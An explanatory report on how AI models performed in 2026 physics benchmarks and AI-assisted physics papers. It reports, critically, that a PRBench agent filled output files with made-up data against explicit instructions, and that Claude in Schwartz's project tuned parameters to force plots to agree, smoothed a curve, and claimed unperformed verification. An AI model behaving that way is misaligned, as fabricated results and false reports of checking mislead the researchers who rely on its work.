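Astra's 98 per cent is surprisingly high compared with the scores on older physics benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, scored only 32.3 per cent when the testing company Artificial Analysis ran it on CritPt, a set of research-level problems written by physicists. A Yale group that includes John Sous suspected that the benchmarks were at fault.

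In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine six benchmarks. On four of them, the original graders had rejected GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to 250 of 502 questions. The physicists attributed 143 of these rejections to a defective question or answer key, 95 to the grading software, and 12 to errors in the model's physics. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the answer key had √6*P*/18, which is equal. Another question asked how long an electron took to reach a detector, but gave neither a distance nor a speed.

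The figure of 12 out of 250 is not the model's error rate. On two of the benchmarks, the auditors reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every one of up to five attempts. This filtered out occasional slips and left a high share of questions with broken answer keys. The auditors also blamed any defective question for the failure, even if the model had made a mistake too. After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol still failed about one attempt in five on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known collection of difficult questions. The audit shows that the old scores were far too low, but it is weaker evidence that the models are nearly perfect.

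The most striking corrected score, 94.4 per cent on CritPt, differs from the original 32.3 per cent in almost every respect:

| | Original CritPt score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 70 | 54 |
| Reference answers | Official, unpublished | Worked out by the auditors |
| Measure | Average over five attempts | Solved at least once in four attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 94.4% |

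The change of measure alone can make a large difference. A model with a 50 per cent chance of solving each question on each attempt would average 50 per cent, but it would solve about 94 per cent of the questions at least once in four attempts, because 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.94. The corrected CritPt score is 87.5 per cent on the stricter measure, the average over attempts.

The auditors also repaired the wording of 19 challenges. One was to find the lowest energy of the Kitaev honeycomb model, in which neighbouring spins on a hexagonal lattice interact. The wording didn't specify whether the formula for the energy uses Pauli matrices or spin operators, which are half as large. Each term in the energy multiplies two of them, so the choice changes the answer by a factor of four. Both conventions are common, and whoever wrote the question was presumably so used to one that they didn't think to specify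 it.

Even so, leaving out difficult challenges can't explain most of the gap. Before repairing anything, the Yale group tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the 56 challenges they had audited, and it averaged 82.6 per cent by their reference answers. Even if it had failed every attempt at the other 14, it would have averaged 66 per cent over all 70, about twice the official score. The rest of the gap must come from the reference answers, the grading or the way the model was run, including the tools it could use. Outsiders can't check the official answers, but Anthropic had experts correct the CritPt problems separately, and its model Claude Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4 per cent.

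In the same audit, Ansari and colleagues gave several open problems in theoretical physics to groups of GPT-based agents, organised in ways that had worked on open conjectures in mathematics. The agents made considerably less progress than they had in mathematics and did not fully solve any of the problems.

### Thirty published simulations

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether AI agents could reproduce the numerical results of a published paper. More than 20 research groups at Peking University chose 30 papers from 11 areas of physics, including plasma physics, quantum optics and nuclear physics. Specialists first reproduced the results themselves. Each agent then received the text of a paper and a list of required outputs, and had to write the simulation from scratch and run it. The time limit ranged from 13 minutes to six hours, depending on the paper.

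An AI grader compared the agent's work with the specialists' code and data, and combined four marks:

score = 0.05 × method + 0.30 × code + 0.60 × data + 0.05 × completeness.

The first mark was for identifying the right formulas and algorithms, and the last was for delivering all the required files. A reproduction counted as successful only if all four marks were above 90 per cent.

The team tested six combinations of model and software, with models from late 2025 and early 2026, and ran each one three times per paper. The best, OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34 per cent overall, with 78 per cent for method and 92 per cent for completeness, but only 43 per cent for code and 21 per cent for data. No agent successfully reproduced any of the papers. The Yale audit is a reason to be wary of automatic graders, but a data score of 21 per cent is so far below 90 that grading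 errors are unlikely to explain the whole shortfall.

The agents usually recognised the right equations and then went wrong in the program:

- In a calculation of how a strong laser field tears electrons from atoms, an agent reversed the condition for an electron to escape, and so left out the main ways in which it happens.
- In a calculation of a very short laser pulse, the agent omitted a reordering step that standard Fourier-transform software needs. The pulse moved by 500 femtoseconds, and its intensity in the required time window fell to almost zero.
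- In a model of the atomic nucleus, the particles should shape the forces that act on them, so the program has to repeat the calculation until the two agree, as in density functional theory. The agent used fixed forces. The size and total binding energy of the nucleus came out reasonably well, but the energies of individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, when the allowed error was 0.5 million.

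Programs with mistakes like these often ran without an error message and produced plausible curves. Qiu and colleagues found that the agents rarely traced a strange result back to its cause. Some made up data. One agent couldn't get a simulation of interacting quantum particles to work, so it filled the output files using a decay formula with constants it had written in by hand, although the instructions explicitly forbade this.

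### What a paper leaves out

The agents also had to supply details missing from the papers. Qiu and colleagues chose only papers that describe their methods thoroughly, but even such papers often include only part of the starting values, the grid, or the rule for deciding when a calculation has converged (when further refinement no longer changes the answer). The agents tended to fill these gaps with the most common choice, whether or not it suited the paper. In an older paper on the force between quarks, *k* stood for the strength of that force, but an agent took it for κ, a parameter that modern programs use in place of the quark mass.

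A calculation on a single boron atom shows how much a short description can leave open. In a paper, a physicist might write only that the energies come from the local density approximation (LDA), the simplest form of density functional theory. TheoPhysEval includes this calculation in its set of linked problems, and the contributor wrote out the details that such a sentence omits:

- **Formula.** There are several published versions of the LDA. Two common ones give results that differ by more than the required accuracy of 10⁻⁴ hartree, or about 0.003 electronvolts.
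- **Shape and spin.** Boron has one electron in an orbital that points in a particular direction. The program has to average the orbital over all directions and ignore the electron's spin.
- **Units.** The density is the number of electrons per cubic bohr (a bohr is about 0.05 nanometres). Many programs store it multiplied by 4π*r*², where *r* is the distance from the nucleus, and someone who mixes up the two gets a different number.
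- **Discretisation.** The program calculates the solution only at certain distances from the nucleus. The prompt requires several runs with finer and finer grids, to show how quickly the energy settles down, and does not accept a number from a single grid.
- **A test case.** The program should first calculate an ion with one electron, for which the exact energies follow from a formula. Some natural ways of putting the equation on a grid give badly wrong energies that look normal and can get worse as the grid becomes finer.

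An expert would supply most of this without noticing. She may have learned about the unreliable grids as a student, when a supervisor told her that her energies were impossible. The group then added the fix to its code and has used it ever since. Her papers describe what is new, and reviewers from the same field don't notice what she leaves out because they have the same habits. A model trained mainly on published text will be exposed to less of this knowledge than a student who works beside her, even though none of it is secret or particularly deep.

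With web search, GPT-6 Astra solved the whole linked set, which also includes magnesium. An AI agent of autumn 2026 can therefore write an accurate simulation of an atom from scratch when someone has written down the choices that usually go unstated. The agents in PRBench had less capable models and no such instructions, so the two tests can't show whether the model or the instructions mattered more.

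### Newer models on open-ended projects

A third test, from November 2026, helps to separate the two explanations. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 tasks from 42 physicists, each based on the physicist's own research. Each prompt resembles what the head of a research group might tell someone starting a project. Reviewers checked that it left out anything a competent researcher should know or be able to work out. The agent has up to ten hours to produce numerical results and a paper. The next section covers writing papers, and the table gives only the share of attempts in which all the numerical results passed.

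| Model | TheoPhysEval, with web search | FrontierPhysics, numerical results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 20% |

The gap between solving set problems and doing a whole piece of research therefore remains when the same models do both. It has narrowed quickly, though, since Astra passed twice as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents that scored zero on PRBench were those of early 2026, so it would be wrong to quote that result as a measure of what agents can do now.

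Besides the missing instructions, the two tests differ in the length of their tasks. The original projects in FrontierPhysics took an average of about 270 days, according to contributors, compared with about a day for a problem in TheoPhysEval. Length alone can make failure much more likely. An agent with a 98 per cent chance of getting each step right would complete a 45-step project without error only 40 per cent of the time. The grading was also strict, and in an earlier round the reviewers found that 9 of Astra's 168 attempts had been failed unfairly.

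However, the physicists who read Astra's failed attempts found few plain mistakes in physics or calculation. They judged that 48 per cent of the failures involved a lack of rigour, 34 per cent poor intuition about what was important, and 27 per cent poor use of the literature. Many attempts had more than one of these problems. Some agents, for example, kept adjusting the wrong setting when a program went wrong, or couldn't tell which source of error in an experiment mattered most. They lacked something close to the knowledge that experts supply without noticing.

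The failures looked different earlier in the year. *PRL-BENCH* (Miao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) turned 100 recent papers from the journal *Physical Review Letters* into tasks and tested six models from early 2026. The best scored 44 out of 100, and for most models about half of the errors came from choosing the wrong concept or formula. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different tasks and categories, but it suggests that gaps in physics knowledge were a bigger obstacle for the earlier models than they are now.

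PRBench's zero could also be a reason to expect automated AI research later than forecast, because an automated AI researcher would have to turn incomplete descriptions into working experiments, as the agents in PRBench had to. This inference was reasonable in March but never strong, since the agents worked from a fairly plain prompt, without a second agent to check their work. AI research also gives clearer feedback than many simulations do. Someone who changes a training method can see whether the model's score goes up, whereas a program with a missing factor may produce a smooth but wrong curve. The results from autumn weaken the inference further but don't eliminate it, because an AI researcher that can't find its own mistakes would waste a lot of expensive experiments.

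Repeated attempts help somewhat. Opus 5.5 got all the numbers right in 46 per cent of its attempts at FrontierPhysics, but succeeded at least once in three attempts on 62.5 per cent of the tasks. The extra successes are useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is right. In mathematics, a formal proof checker can do this. A simulation needs independent tests, like the ion with one electron. You and colleagues describe circular checking as a typical failure of Astra's, in which the agent tested its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption.

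## Physics papers written with AI

Readers can't check a new research result against a known answer, so they need some other reason to believe it. In 2026 OpenAI's models did much of the work on three theoretical physics papers that differ widely in how readers can check them. The first presents a short formula that specialists can test case by case. The second is a proof of more than a hundred pages. The third proposes a quantum theory of gravity, and physicists don't agree on what would count as a successful check.

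### Gluon amplitudes

Gluons carry the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. A scattering amplitude is a complex number that gives the probability of particular particles colliding and turning into others. Physicists usually calculate it by adding up Feynman diagrams, each representing one way the collision could happen. The number of diagrams grows faster than exponentially with the number of particles, yet the sum often simplifies to a short expression. In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor found a one-line formula for a whole family of gluon amplitudes.

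A gluon's spin points either along its motion (plus) or against it (minus). The Parke–Taylor formula covers collisions with two minus gluons and any number of plus gluons. With only one minus, physicists generally took the amplitude to be zero at "tree level", the leading approximation, which uses only diagrams without closed loops. The usual argument has three steps:

1. Each of the *n* gluons brings a polarisation vector, which describes the direction of its field. The amplitude is a single number, so each of these vectors has to pair off in a product with another polarisation vector or with a momentum.
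2. The vectors depend on a reference direction that the physicist can choose freely. With one minus gluon, a suitable choice makes all products between polarisation vectors zero.
3. Every polarisation vector must then pair with a momentum. The diagrams supply at most *n* − 2 momenta, which is too few, so the amplitude is zero.

Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, exploit a gap in step 2. For two massless particles,

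(*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)² = ⟨*ij*⟩ [*ij*],

where the two brackets come from two halves into which each momentum can be split. The convenient reference direction puts brackets of the first kind in a denominator, so it isn't allowed when they are zero. In ordinary spacetime, both brackets vanish together. In "Klein space", which has two dimensions of time and two of space, the first can vanish while the second doesn't, and there the amplitude can be non-zero. Theorists use Klein space as a mathematical tool, and no collider could measure this result.

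Andrew Strominger of Harvard chose the problem. He, Alfredo Guevara and David Skinner already suspected that the amplitudes could be non-zero, and Guevara had worked out an extremely complicated expression for them, with 32 terms for six gluons. They couldn't simplify it, and when they tried ChatGPT in spring 2025, it "just fumbled", Strominger told the Harvard Gazette (*Can a chatbot be a co-author?*). Alexandru Lupsasca, a former student of Strominger's who had joined OpenAI, then invited him to bring a hard problem to the company.

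GPT-5.2 Pro proposed a formula for the case in which one minus gluon decays into *n* − 1 plus gluons. Apart from some standard factors, the amplitude is

*A* = ∏ₘ ½ ( sg[*m*, *m*+1] + sg[1, 2+…+*m*] ), for *m* from 2 to *n* − 1,

where sg is the sign, +1 or −1, of a bracket of the second kind, and 2+…+*m* means adding the corresponding halves of the momenta. Each factor is +1, −1 or 0, and therefore so is the whole amplitude. For six gluons, the formula has four factors.

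An internal OpenAI model then ran for 12 hours and proved the formula for every *n*. The four physicists spent a week working through the solution, checking it by hand and writing the paper. For the check, they used the Berends–Giele recursion, which builds up an amplitude from smaller groups of gluons and is equivalent to adding the diagrams. They also confirmed that the formula behaves correctly when one gluon's energy goes to zero and satisfies several identities that aren't obvious from its form. A wrong formula would be unlikely to pass all these tests.

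Other specialists have begun to take the result into account. In August, *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) still explained why these amplitudes vanish in general, but cited the new work for the exception. In March, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) extended the argument to gravitons, the hypothetical quanta of gravity. GPT-5.2 Pro helped with that paper too, according to OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026).

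Lupsasca, who works for OpenAI, called the gluon result the first significant discovery in theoretical physics made by an AI. "Significant" seems generous so far. Guevara and colleagues write that the role of these amplitudes in the wider theory "remains to be understood", and Strominger expects the details to interest only experts in a sub-field. Strominger also said that his group might have found the trick the next day or might never have found it.

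### Putting the electroweak force on a lattice

Since the 1970s physicists have calculated the effects of the strong force by replacing spacetime with a grid, or lattice, with matter particles on the points and the force field on the links between them. Nobody has done the same for the whole electroweak force, which combines electromagnetism with the weak force, because it acts differently on left-handed and right-handed particles, and a lattice tends to mix the two.

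The simplest lattice equation for a particle replaces its momentum *p* with sin(*ap*)/*a*, where *a* is the lattice spacing. The two are nearly equal when *p* is small, but the sine is also zero at *p* = π/*a*. This extra zero doubles the number of particles for each of the four directions, so one particle becomes 2⁴ = 16. The spurious particles include both left- and right-handed ones, which spoils the distinction between the two. In 1981 Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved that every lattice version that meets a few reasonable conditions has this problem.

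In the 1990s Rajamani Narayanan, Herbert Neuberger and Martin Lüscher found a way round the theorem by changing what "left-handed" means on a lattice. The usual test uses a matrix called γ₅. The new one uses

γ̂₅ = γ₅(1 − *aD*),

where *D* is the operator that governs how the particle moves. This gives an exact distinction without extra particles. But *D* depends on the force field, so now the set of left-handed states does too. To calculate anything, a physicist has to sum over those states, and for every force field the sum contains a phase, an angle that the definition leaves open.

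The phases have to vary smoothly, and each link's influence on them has to fall off quickly with distance. They also have to respect gauge invariance, the rule that certain local changes in how one describes the fields don't affect the physics. In 1998 Lüscher showed how to choose such phases for abelian theories, whose force fields are of the simple kind found in electromagnetism. His method gradually shrinks the force field to zero. The weak and strong forces are non-abelian, and their field strength has the rough form

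*F* = ∂*A* + *A*²,

where *A* is the potential that describes the field. Suppose the first term is 10 and the second is −9.9, so that *F* is 0.1. Halving *A* makes the terms 5 and −2.475, and *F* rises to about 2.5. Shrinking the potential has made the field 25 times stronger. The method only works while the field on the lattice stays weak, so here it breaks down.

Nathaniel Craig of the University of California, Santa Barbara, who also works at OpenAI, announced a way round this in October. Craig (2026), in *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions*, never shrinks the field:

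1. From the original links, he reconstructs a smooth force field.
2. He samples this field on finer and finer lattices, with a third of the original spacing, then a ninth, and so on.
3. He compares the left-handed states on each lattice with those on the next. If *P*₀, *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on are the phases that the states pick up when the force field is taken round a closed loop, each comparison gives a ratio of neighbouring phases. When he multiplies the ratios, everything in between cancels: (*P*₀/*P*₁)(*P*₁/*P*₂)…(*P*ₖ₋₁/*P*ₖ) = *P*₀/*P*ₖ.
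4. He shows that *P*ₖ approaches 1 on the finest lattices. The product therefore approaches *P*₀, the phase that the original lattice needs.

The sum behind these phases converges because the charges of the known particles cancel in a particular combination. Physicists have long known that the continuum theory needs the same cancellation.

Craig chose the problem, apparently his first in lattice theory, and suggested extending Lüscher's result by refining the lattice. He worked on the strategy over several rounds with GPT-6 Astra and outside experts, and he describes the final proof as "Astra-led". He wrote some sections of the paper himself and heavily rewrote Astra's drafts of the rest.

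This proof is much harder to check than the gluon formula. Astra also verified the main argument in Lean and ran tests on a similar theory in two dimensions. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement is the one physicists mean. The Riemann hypothesis already had a formal statement in Mathlib, whereas Craig's theorem presumably needed many new definitions. The model that led the proof also did the checking.

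Human specialists may therefore be the more important safeguard. Craig says that Maarten Golterman and Yigal Shamir, who have worked on this problem for decades, questioned him throughout the project and were essential to it. Their involvement is reassuring, though his thanks don't mean that they vouch for every step. As of early December, no lattice specialist seems to have published a detailed assessment.

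If the proof is right, it gives what Craig calls a "candidate" definition of the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles, on a lattice with fixed spacing. Real spacetime has no known spacing, and he says that defining the theory without one is still an open problem. He also describes the construction as one of principle rather than practice, so it won't lead to new simulations soon.

Lüscher's approach had produced little since about 2000, apart from a few special cases. AI makes it easier to revive research programmes that people gave up because the proofs were too laborious. But more proofs won't help programmes that stalled because the idea behind them is wrong or too limited.

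### Quantum gravity from the null cone

Venkatesa Chandrasekaran's paper appeared on 25 November and makes by far the largest claim. In general relativity, gravity is the curvature of spacetime. Physicists can treat small ripples in the curvature as gravitons and calculate how they scatter, but at higher accuracy the answers become infinite. To cancel the infinities, physicists would need infinitely many new constants and would have to measure each one.

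Chandrasekaran (2026), in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, starts with light. A flash of light spreads out along a "null cone" in spacetime. The cone spreading from one event meets the cone converging on a later event, and together they enclose a region called a causal diamond. He solves part of Einstein's equations on the two cones, which leaves a set of variables that one can choose freely. He then turns these variables into quantum operators. He reports four main results:

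- The amplitude for creating and annihilating a pair of gravitons is finite.
- A causal diamond of limited size has a finite number of independent quantum states.
- A black hole's entropy is proportional to its area, as Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking found in the 1970s, with a small correction that Ashoke Sen had calculated by another method.
- Einstein's equations, with their first quantum correction, follow at low energies.

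The first result may seem to contradict the infinities that others find. Chandrasekaran says that they come from expanding in powers of the gravitational constant *G* before adding up the intermediate states. A simple integral, which isn't from his paper, shows how this can happen:

∫₀^∞ d*k* / [(1 + *k*)(1 + *Gk*)] = ln(1/*G*) / (1 − *G*).

For *G* = 0.01 the answer is about 4.65. But expanding in powers of *G* first gives the leading term ∫ d*k*/(1 + *k*), which is infinite.

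The second result depends on how gravitational waves affect light. They distort a bundle of light rays, and the distortion makes the bundle converge:

dθ/dλ = −θ²/2 − σ²,

where λ measures progress along the rays, θ is the rate at which the bundle's area grows, and σ² is the strength of the distortion. The stronger the waves, the further the rays have to travel to reach a given area. Chandrasekaran uses λ as a clock, so a limit on the clock also limits the waves inside the diamond. In a simpler two-dimensional model, matter doesn't affect the clock in this way, and he finds infinitely many states.

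The agreement with Sen is limited evidence for Chandrasekaran's theory. Sen's correction depends only on the low-energy behaviour of gravity, so any theory that reduces to general relativity should give the same number. Matching it therefore doesn't favour Chandrasekaran's theory over its rivals, though a mismatch would have been a serious problem.

The title page lists only Stanford as his affiliation, but he also works at OpenAI and thanks his colleagues there in the acknowledgements. He writes that he developed several of the calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra over many months, using about 400 million tokens that OpenAI provided. According to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026), he had said at an OpenAI event in October that in such work the scientist chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges whether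 the answer matters, while agents calculate, explore alternatives and revise the arguments.

The paper runs to almost 80 pages with its appendices, and the strongest objections are to its assumptions. In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026), Jonathan Oppenheim, who works on quantum gravity at University College London, calls Chandrasekaran a serious physicist but says that the paper "doesn't even come close" to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. He objects to its basic method, canonical quantisation, in which physicists start with a classical theory, replace its variables with operators, and hope for a sensible result. The original version of this programme stalled in the 1980s, and he says that the new paper solves none of its big problems.

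One of those problems is the order of multiplication. For a position *q* and a momentum *p*, the expressions ½(*q*²*p*² + *p*²*q*²) and *qp*²*q* are equal if *q* and *p* are ordinary numbers. As quantum operators, they differ by ħ², where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The same classical theory can therefore lead to different quantum theories. Chandrasekaran uses Hermann Weyl's standard symmetric rule to choose the order, but the rule isn't guaranteed to give the correct quantum theory.

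Oppenheim adds that a theory built this way may not reproduce general relativity at large scales. Chandrasekaran offers a derivation of Einstein's equations, but it applies only to states that start close to a single classical spacetime, and only while they stay close to it.

The Russian report *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026) cites an unnamed critic who sees a more basic gap. General relativity has to give the same physics whatever coordinates one uses. According to the critic, Chandrasekaran assumes this as an axiom and proves neither that a consistent quantum theory can satisfy all his axioms nor that his way of solving the classical equations uniquely determines the quantum behaviour. If the critic is right, the four results are conditional on the axioms being consistent, because contradictory axioms can lead to any conclusion.

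Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University and a long-standing critic of fundamental physics, was harsher, dismissing the paper as worthless and a publicity stunt by OpenAI, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*. He said he had looked through thousands of papers with similar claims and that none had held up. That is a good reason to expect this paper to fail too, but it doesn't identify an error in it.

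The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri was more favourable. Rzeczpospolita quotes him as saying that the paper contains an enormous amount of material that would have taken years before AI and now takes perhaps a few months. He and Oppenheim could both be right, since Kajuri is praising the speed of the work and Oppenheim is disputing what it establishes.

Experiments can't settle the question for now. Nobody can measure a small correction to a black hole's entropy, and РБК-Україна's *400 млн токенів GPT-6* notes that researchers still have to find out whether the theory makes any measurable predictions that other theories don't. The theory also covers only spacetime without matter. As of early December, Chandrasekaran doesn't appear to have replied publicly to his critics.

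### What supervision caught, and what it missed

In "Vibe physics", an essay that Anthropic published in March 2026, the Harvard particle theorist Matthew Schwartz described in unusual detail how he guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a whole research project without editing a file himself. He chose a problem that would suit a second-year graduate student so that he could judge the answer.

The project concerned the sprays of particles produced when an electron and a positron collide. A number called the C-parameter measures the shape of the spray. The simplest calculation predicts a sudden step in how often each shape occurs when the C-parameter is ¾, but the step is an artefact of the approximation. To get a realistic curve, a theorist has to add up the largest terms from every order of the calculation.

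The paper took two weeks, more than 110 drafts and about 36 million tokens. Schwartz estimated that the same project would have taken one to two years with a student, or three to five months if he had done it alone. He also caught serious errors:

- The central formula was wrong, because Claude had carried it over from a similar problem without adapting it.
- When plots disagreed, Claude adjusted parameters until they matched, without looking for the mistake.
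- Claude left out one source of uncertainty because it seemed too large, and smoothed a curve to make it look better.
- Claude said that it had verified results when it hadn't.

Someone who didn't know roughly what the answer should look like could easily have accepted all of this. Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025, and newer models may make fewer such errors. But the supervision took Schwartz 50 to 60 hours, which limits how many projects he can watch this closely. He told Understanding AI that by October he had 20 sessions running at once, each with 10 to 20 agents. Anthropic supplies the tokens. Supervising 20 projects for 55 hours each would take him 1,100 hours, more than half a working year.

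Supervision failed for a paper that Steve Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, published in *Physics Letters B* in late 2025. In it, Hsu examines whether quantum mechanics could be slightly nonlinear without violating relativity. Observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two distant events came first, so a theory has to give the same result whichever event one calculates first. The paper's main idea came from GPT-5, which suggested deriving a test for this from the Tomonaga–Schwinger equation. That equation lets time advance separately at each point in space. Hsu had other copies of AI models check the work, and the journal accepted the paper.

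Woit recounts in *Theoretical Physics Slop* (2025) that Oppenheim needed some time to see that a paper written with AI was wrong. The problem was in the reasoning rather than the algebra; one commenter on Woit's post said that the paper sets out to show one thing but uses the criterion for another. Another pointed out that five pages of correct mathematics on an obscure topic used to be a reliable sign that the writer understood it. Not all the commenters agreed that the paper was nonsense, but the point about correct mathematics holds either way. AI checkers are good at finding a wrong sign but can easily miss that a correct calculation answers the wrong question.

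### More papers and the same readers

From January to October 2026, physicists submitted about 30 per cent more papers to hep-th, the theoretical high-energy physics section of the main preprint server, than in the same months of 2025. According to Understanding AI, the largest annual rise in the previous two decades was 8 per cent. The count doesn't show which papers used AI, but AI seems the most likely explanation for the increase.

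If the same experts spend the same total time reading, each paper now gets about 77 per cent as much attention as before (1/1.3). Schwartz thinks that many of the new papers are badly written but that the science is "probably pretty solid". Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, says nobody has time to read them all. Aron Wall, a physicist at Syracuse University who consults for Anthropic, usually reads a paper only if somebody tells him about it. This saves time, but if many physicists do the same, a good paper by an unknown author will be easier to miss.

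AI can also do some of the checking. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who wrote one of the wrong answers that Astra exposed in TheoPhysEval, now gives Astra one of his old papers every day, and it finds something to correct in nearly all of them. Oppenheim had Claude read the quantum gravity paper, and it listed a dozen or more problems. Such checking is useful when an expert reads the results, but riskier when the AI replaces the expert. Woit cites a report in *Nature* that more than half of researchers now use AI in peer review, often against the rules. If similar models write and referee papers, the referees will tend to miss the mistakes that the models have in common.

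Doing more calculations also doesn't produce more good questions. Strominger, Craig and Chandrasekaran each chose what to work on, and in two of the three cases a human had also set the direction of the solution before the model made its main contribution. Daniel Harlow, who spends nearly all his time deciding what to do, told Understanding AI that LLMs mainly help him catch up on distant parts of physics and find ideas to borrow. He finds this helpful, but it hasn't transformed his work. LLMs could matter more for other physicists, since using one let Craig attempt a problem outside his usual field.

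Physicists have usually learned to choose problems and recognise a suspicious plot by doing long calculations as students. Karch says that students who grind through enough calculations eventually pick up the concepts, and that it isn't clear how they will do so once AI does the routine work. Suvrat Raju, who helped organise TheoPhysEval, has stopped taking new PhD students until he has a better idea of what their future might look like.

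## Finding an unknown law from data

The AI systems described so far worked with laws that physicists already knew or, in the quantum gravity preprint, with assumptions that a physicist chose. But the largest discoveries in physics replaced a law or a concept. By 1904 Hendrik Lorentz had equations for how moving objects shrink and moving clocks slow down, and he attributed these effects to motion through an invisible medium, the aether. A year later Einstein derived the same equations from the principle that light has the same speed for every observer, and dropped the aether. The measurable predictions were the same, but only Einstein's version led to a new theory of gravity.

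It is hard to test whether an AI system could take such a step, because the famous examples are all in LLMs' training data. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a small experiment in which an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters had to pick which of two rival theories reinterpreted the concepts. It was right 87 per cent of the time with the original names and 48 per cent with disguised ones, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The model always got relativity right, even with disguised names, because the formula 1/√(1 − *v*²) identifies it. The experiment used a small model from 2025 and 60 trials per condition, so it provides little evidence about what larger models can do. But a fair test evidently needs either an unpublished law or a model whose training data doesn't include the answer.

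### A network that predicts orbits

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to tides and cannonballs. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. Then they trained a transformer, the type of network used in LLMs, to predict the next position. The model had 109 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and was trained only on coordinates. On new solar systems its predictions were almost perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

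To find out what force law these predictions implied, the researchers went through four steps:

1. They trained the network further to output the force on a planet. For our own solar system, they gave it 1 per cent of the true forces as examples, and its predictions for the rest were poor.
2. They repeated this with 10,000 solar systems, asking only for the strength of the force.
3. They ran symbolic regression on the network's answers. This is a program that searches for a short formula linking a set of numbers, here the force, the two masses and the distance.
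4. They did the same for five separate samples of solar systems.

Newton's law is *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*². The program produced a different formula for each of the five samples, and none was Newton's. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), another was *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁), and three of the five didn't contain the distance. Since cos(cos *x*) lies between 0.54 and 1, the force in the first formula can vary by less than a factor of two. Under Newton's law, the Sun pulls on a planet at Mercury's distance about 6,000 times as hard as on an equally heavy one at Neptune's.

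Fitting a formula to bad numbers produces a strange formula, so these five formulas are better read as a sign that the network predicted forces poorly than as laws it had learned. As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave a simpler model the true masses, positions and velocities, and symbolic regression then recovered Newton's law every time. The comparison was slightly unfair, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit and the transformer could barely have inferred it from positions. But not knowing the mass would only make the overall strength of the force wrong, and doesn't explain why the distance was missing.

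Orbits repeat, so a network can predict them very well from the shape of the path without representing anything that corresponds to a force. Kepler predicted orbits in much the same way. The study is therefore good evidence that a model can predict accurately without having discovered a law, and this applies to the learned weather models too. It doesn't show that neural networks can't find laws. In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues built Newton's laws of motion into a network, trained it on orbits, and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it.

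The main experiment is also weak evidence about LLM agents. An agent could calculate accelerations from the recorded positions and run the symbolic regression itself, while this transformer could only output the next number. The law of gravitation is also already in an LLM's training data, so researchers have to change the law to test whether an LLM can discover it.

### Experiments in invented worlds

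Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, did this for 22 simulated worlds. In one, gravity fades exponentially beyond a certain distance. In another, space itself pushes everything in one direction. The agent knows only that the laws may differ from ours, and it has to find them by experiment:

1. It decides where to put test particles, how fast they start, what charge they carry and when to measure them.
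2. A simulator runs the world and returns the particles' paths, with about 5 per cent of random noise.
3. The agent can propose a law with adjustable constants and have a program fit them to the data so far.
4. After 16 rounds at most, it submits an explanation in words and a program that predicts how particles move.

The prediction score is the mean squared error for particles the agent hasn't seen, divided by the variance of their paths, and must be below 0.1. Another LLM, Claude Opus 4.6, scores the agent's explanation using an expert's marking scheme, and the agent needs at least 9 points out of 10. An agent passes a world only if it meets both conditions in the same attempt.

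| Model | Worlds passed, one attempt | At least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b, Llama 3.3 | 0% | 0% |

The headline result, that the strongest model passed half of the worlds, is therefore based on five attempts. It passed about a quarter on a single attempt.

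One of the easier worlds to follow has a fixed particle and a moving one. The moving particle accelerates towards the fixed one at a rate of

*a* = 0.8 × (*p*₁/*p*₂) × cos(π*t*/2) / *r*,

where *p*₁ is the strength of the source and *p*₂ the moving particle's inertia. The force attracts at time 0, vanishes at time 1, repels at time 2, and repeats every four units of time. In one run, Opus 4.7 noticed in its first data that the velocities went up and down. It measured over longer times, concluded that the force itself depends on time, fitted the constants and submitted the right law after four rounds.

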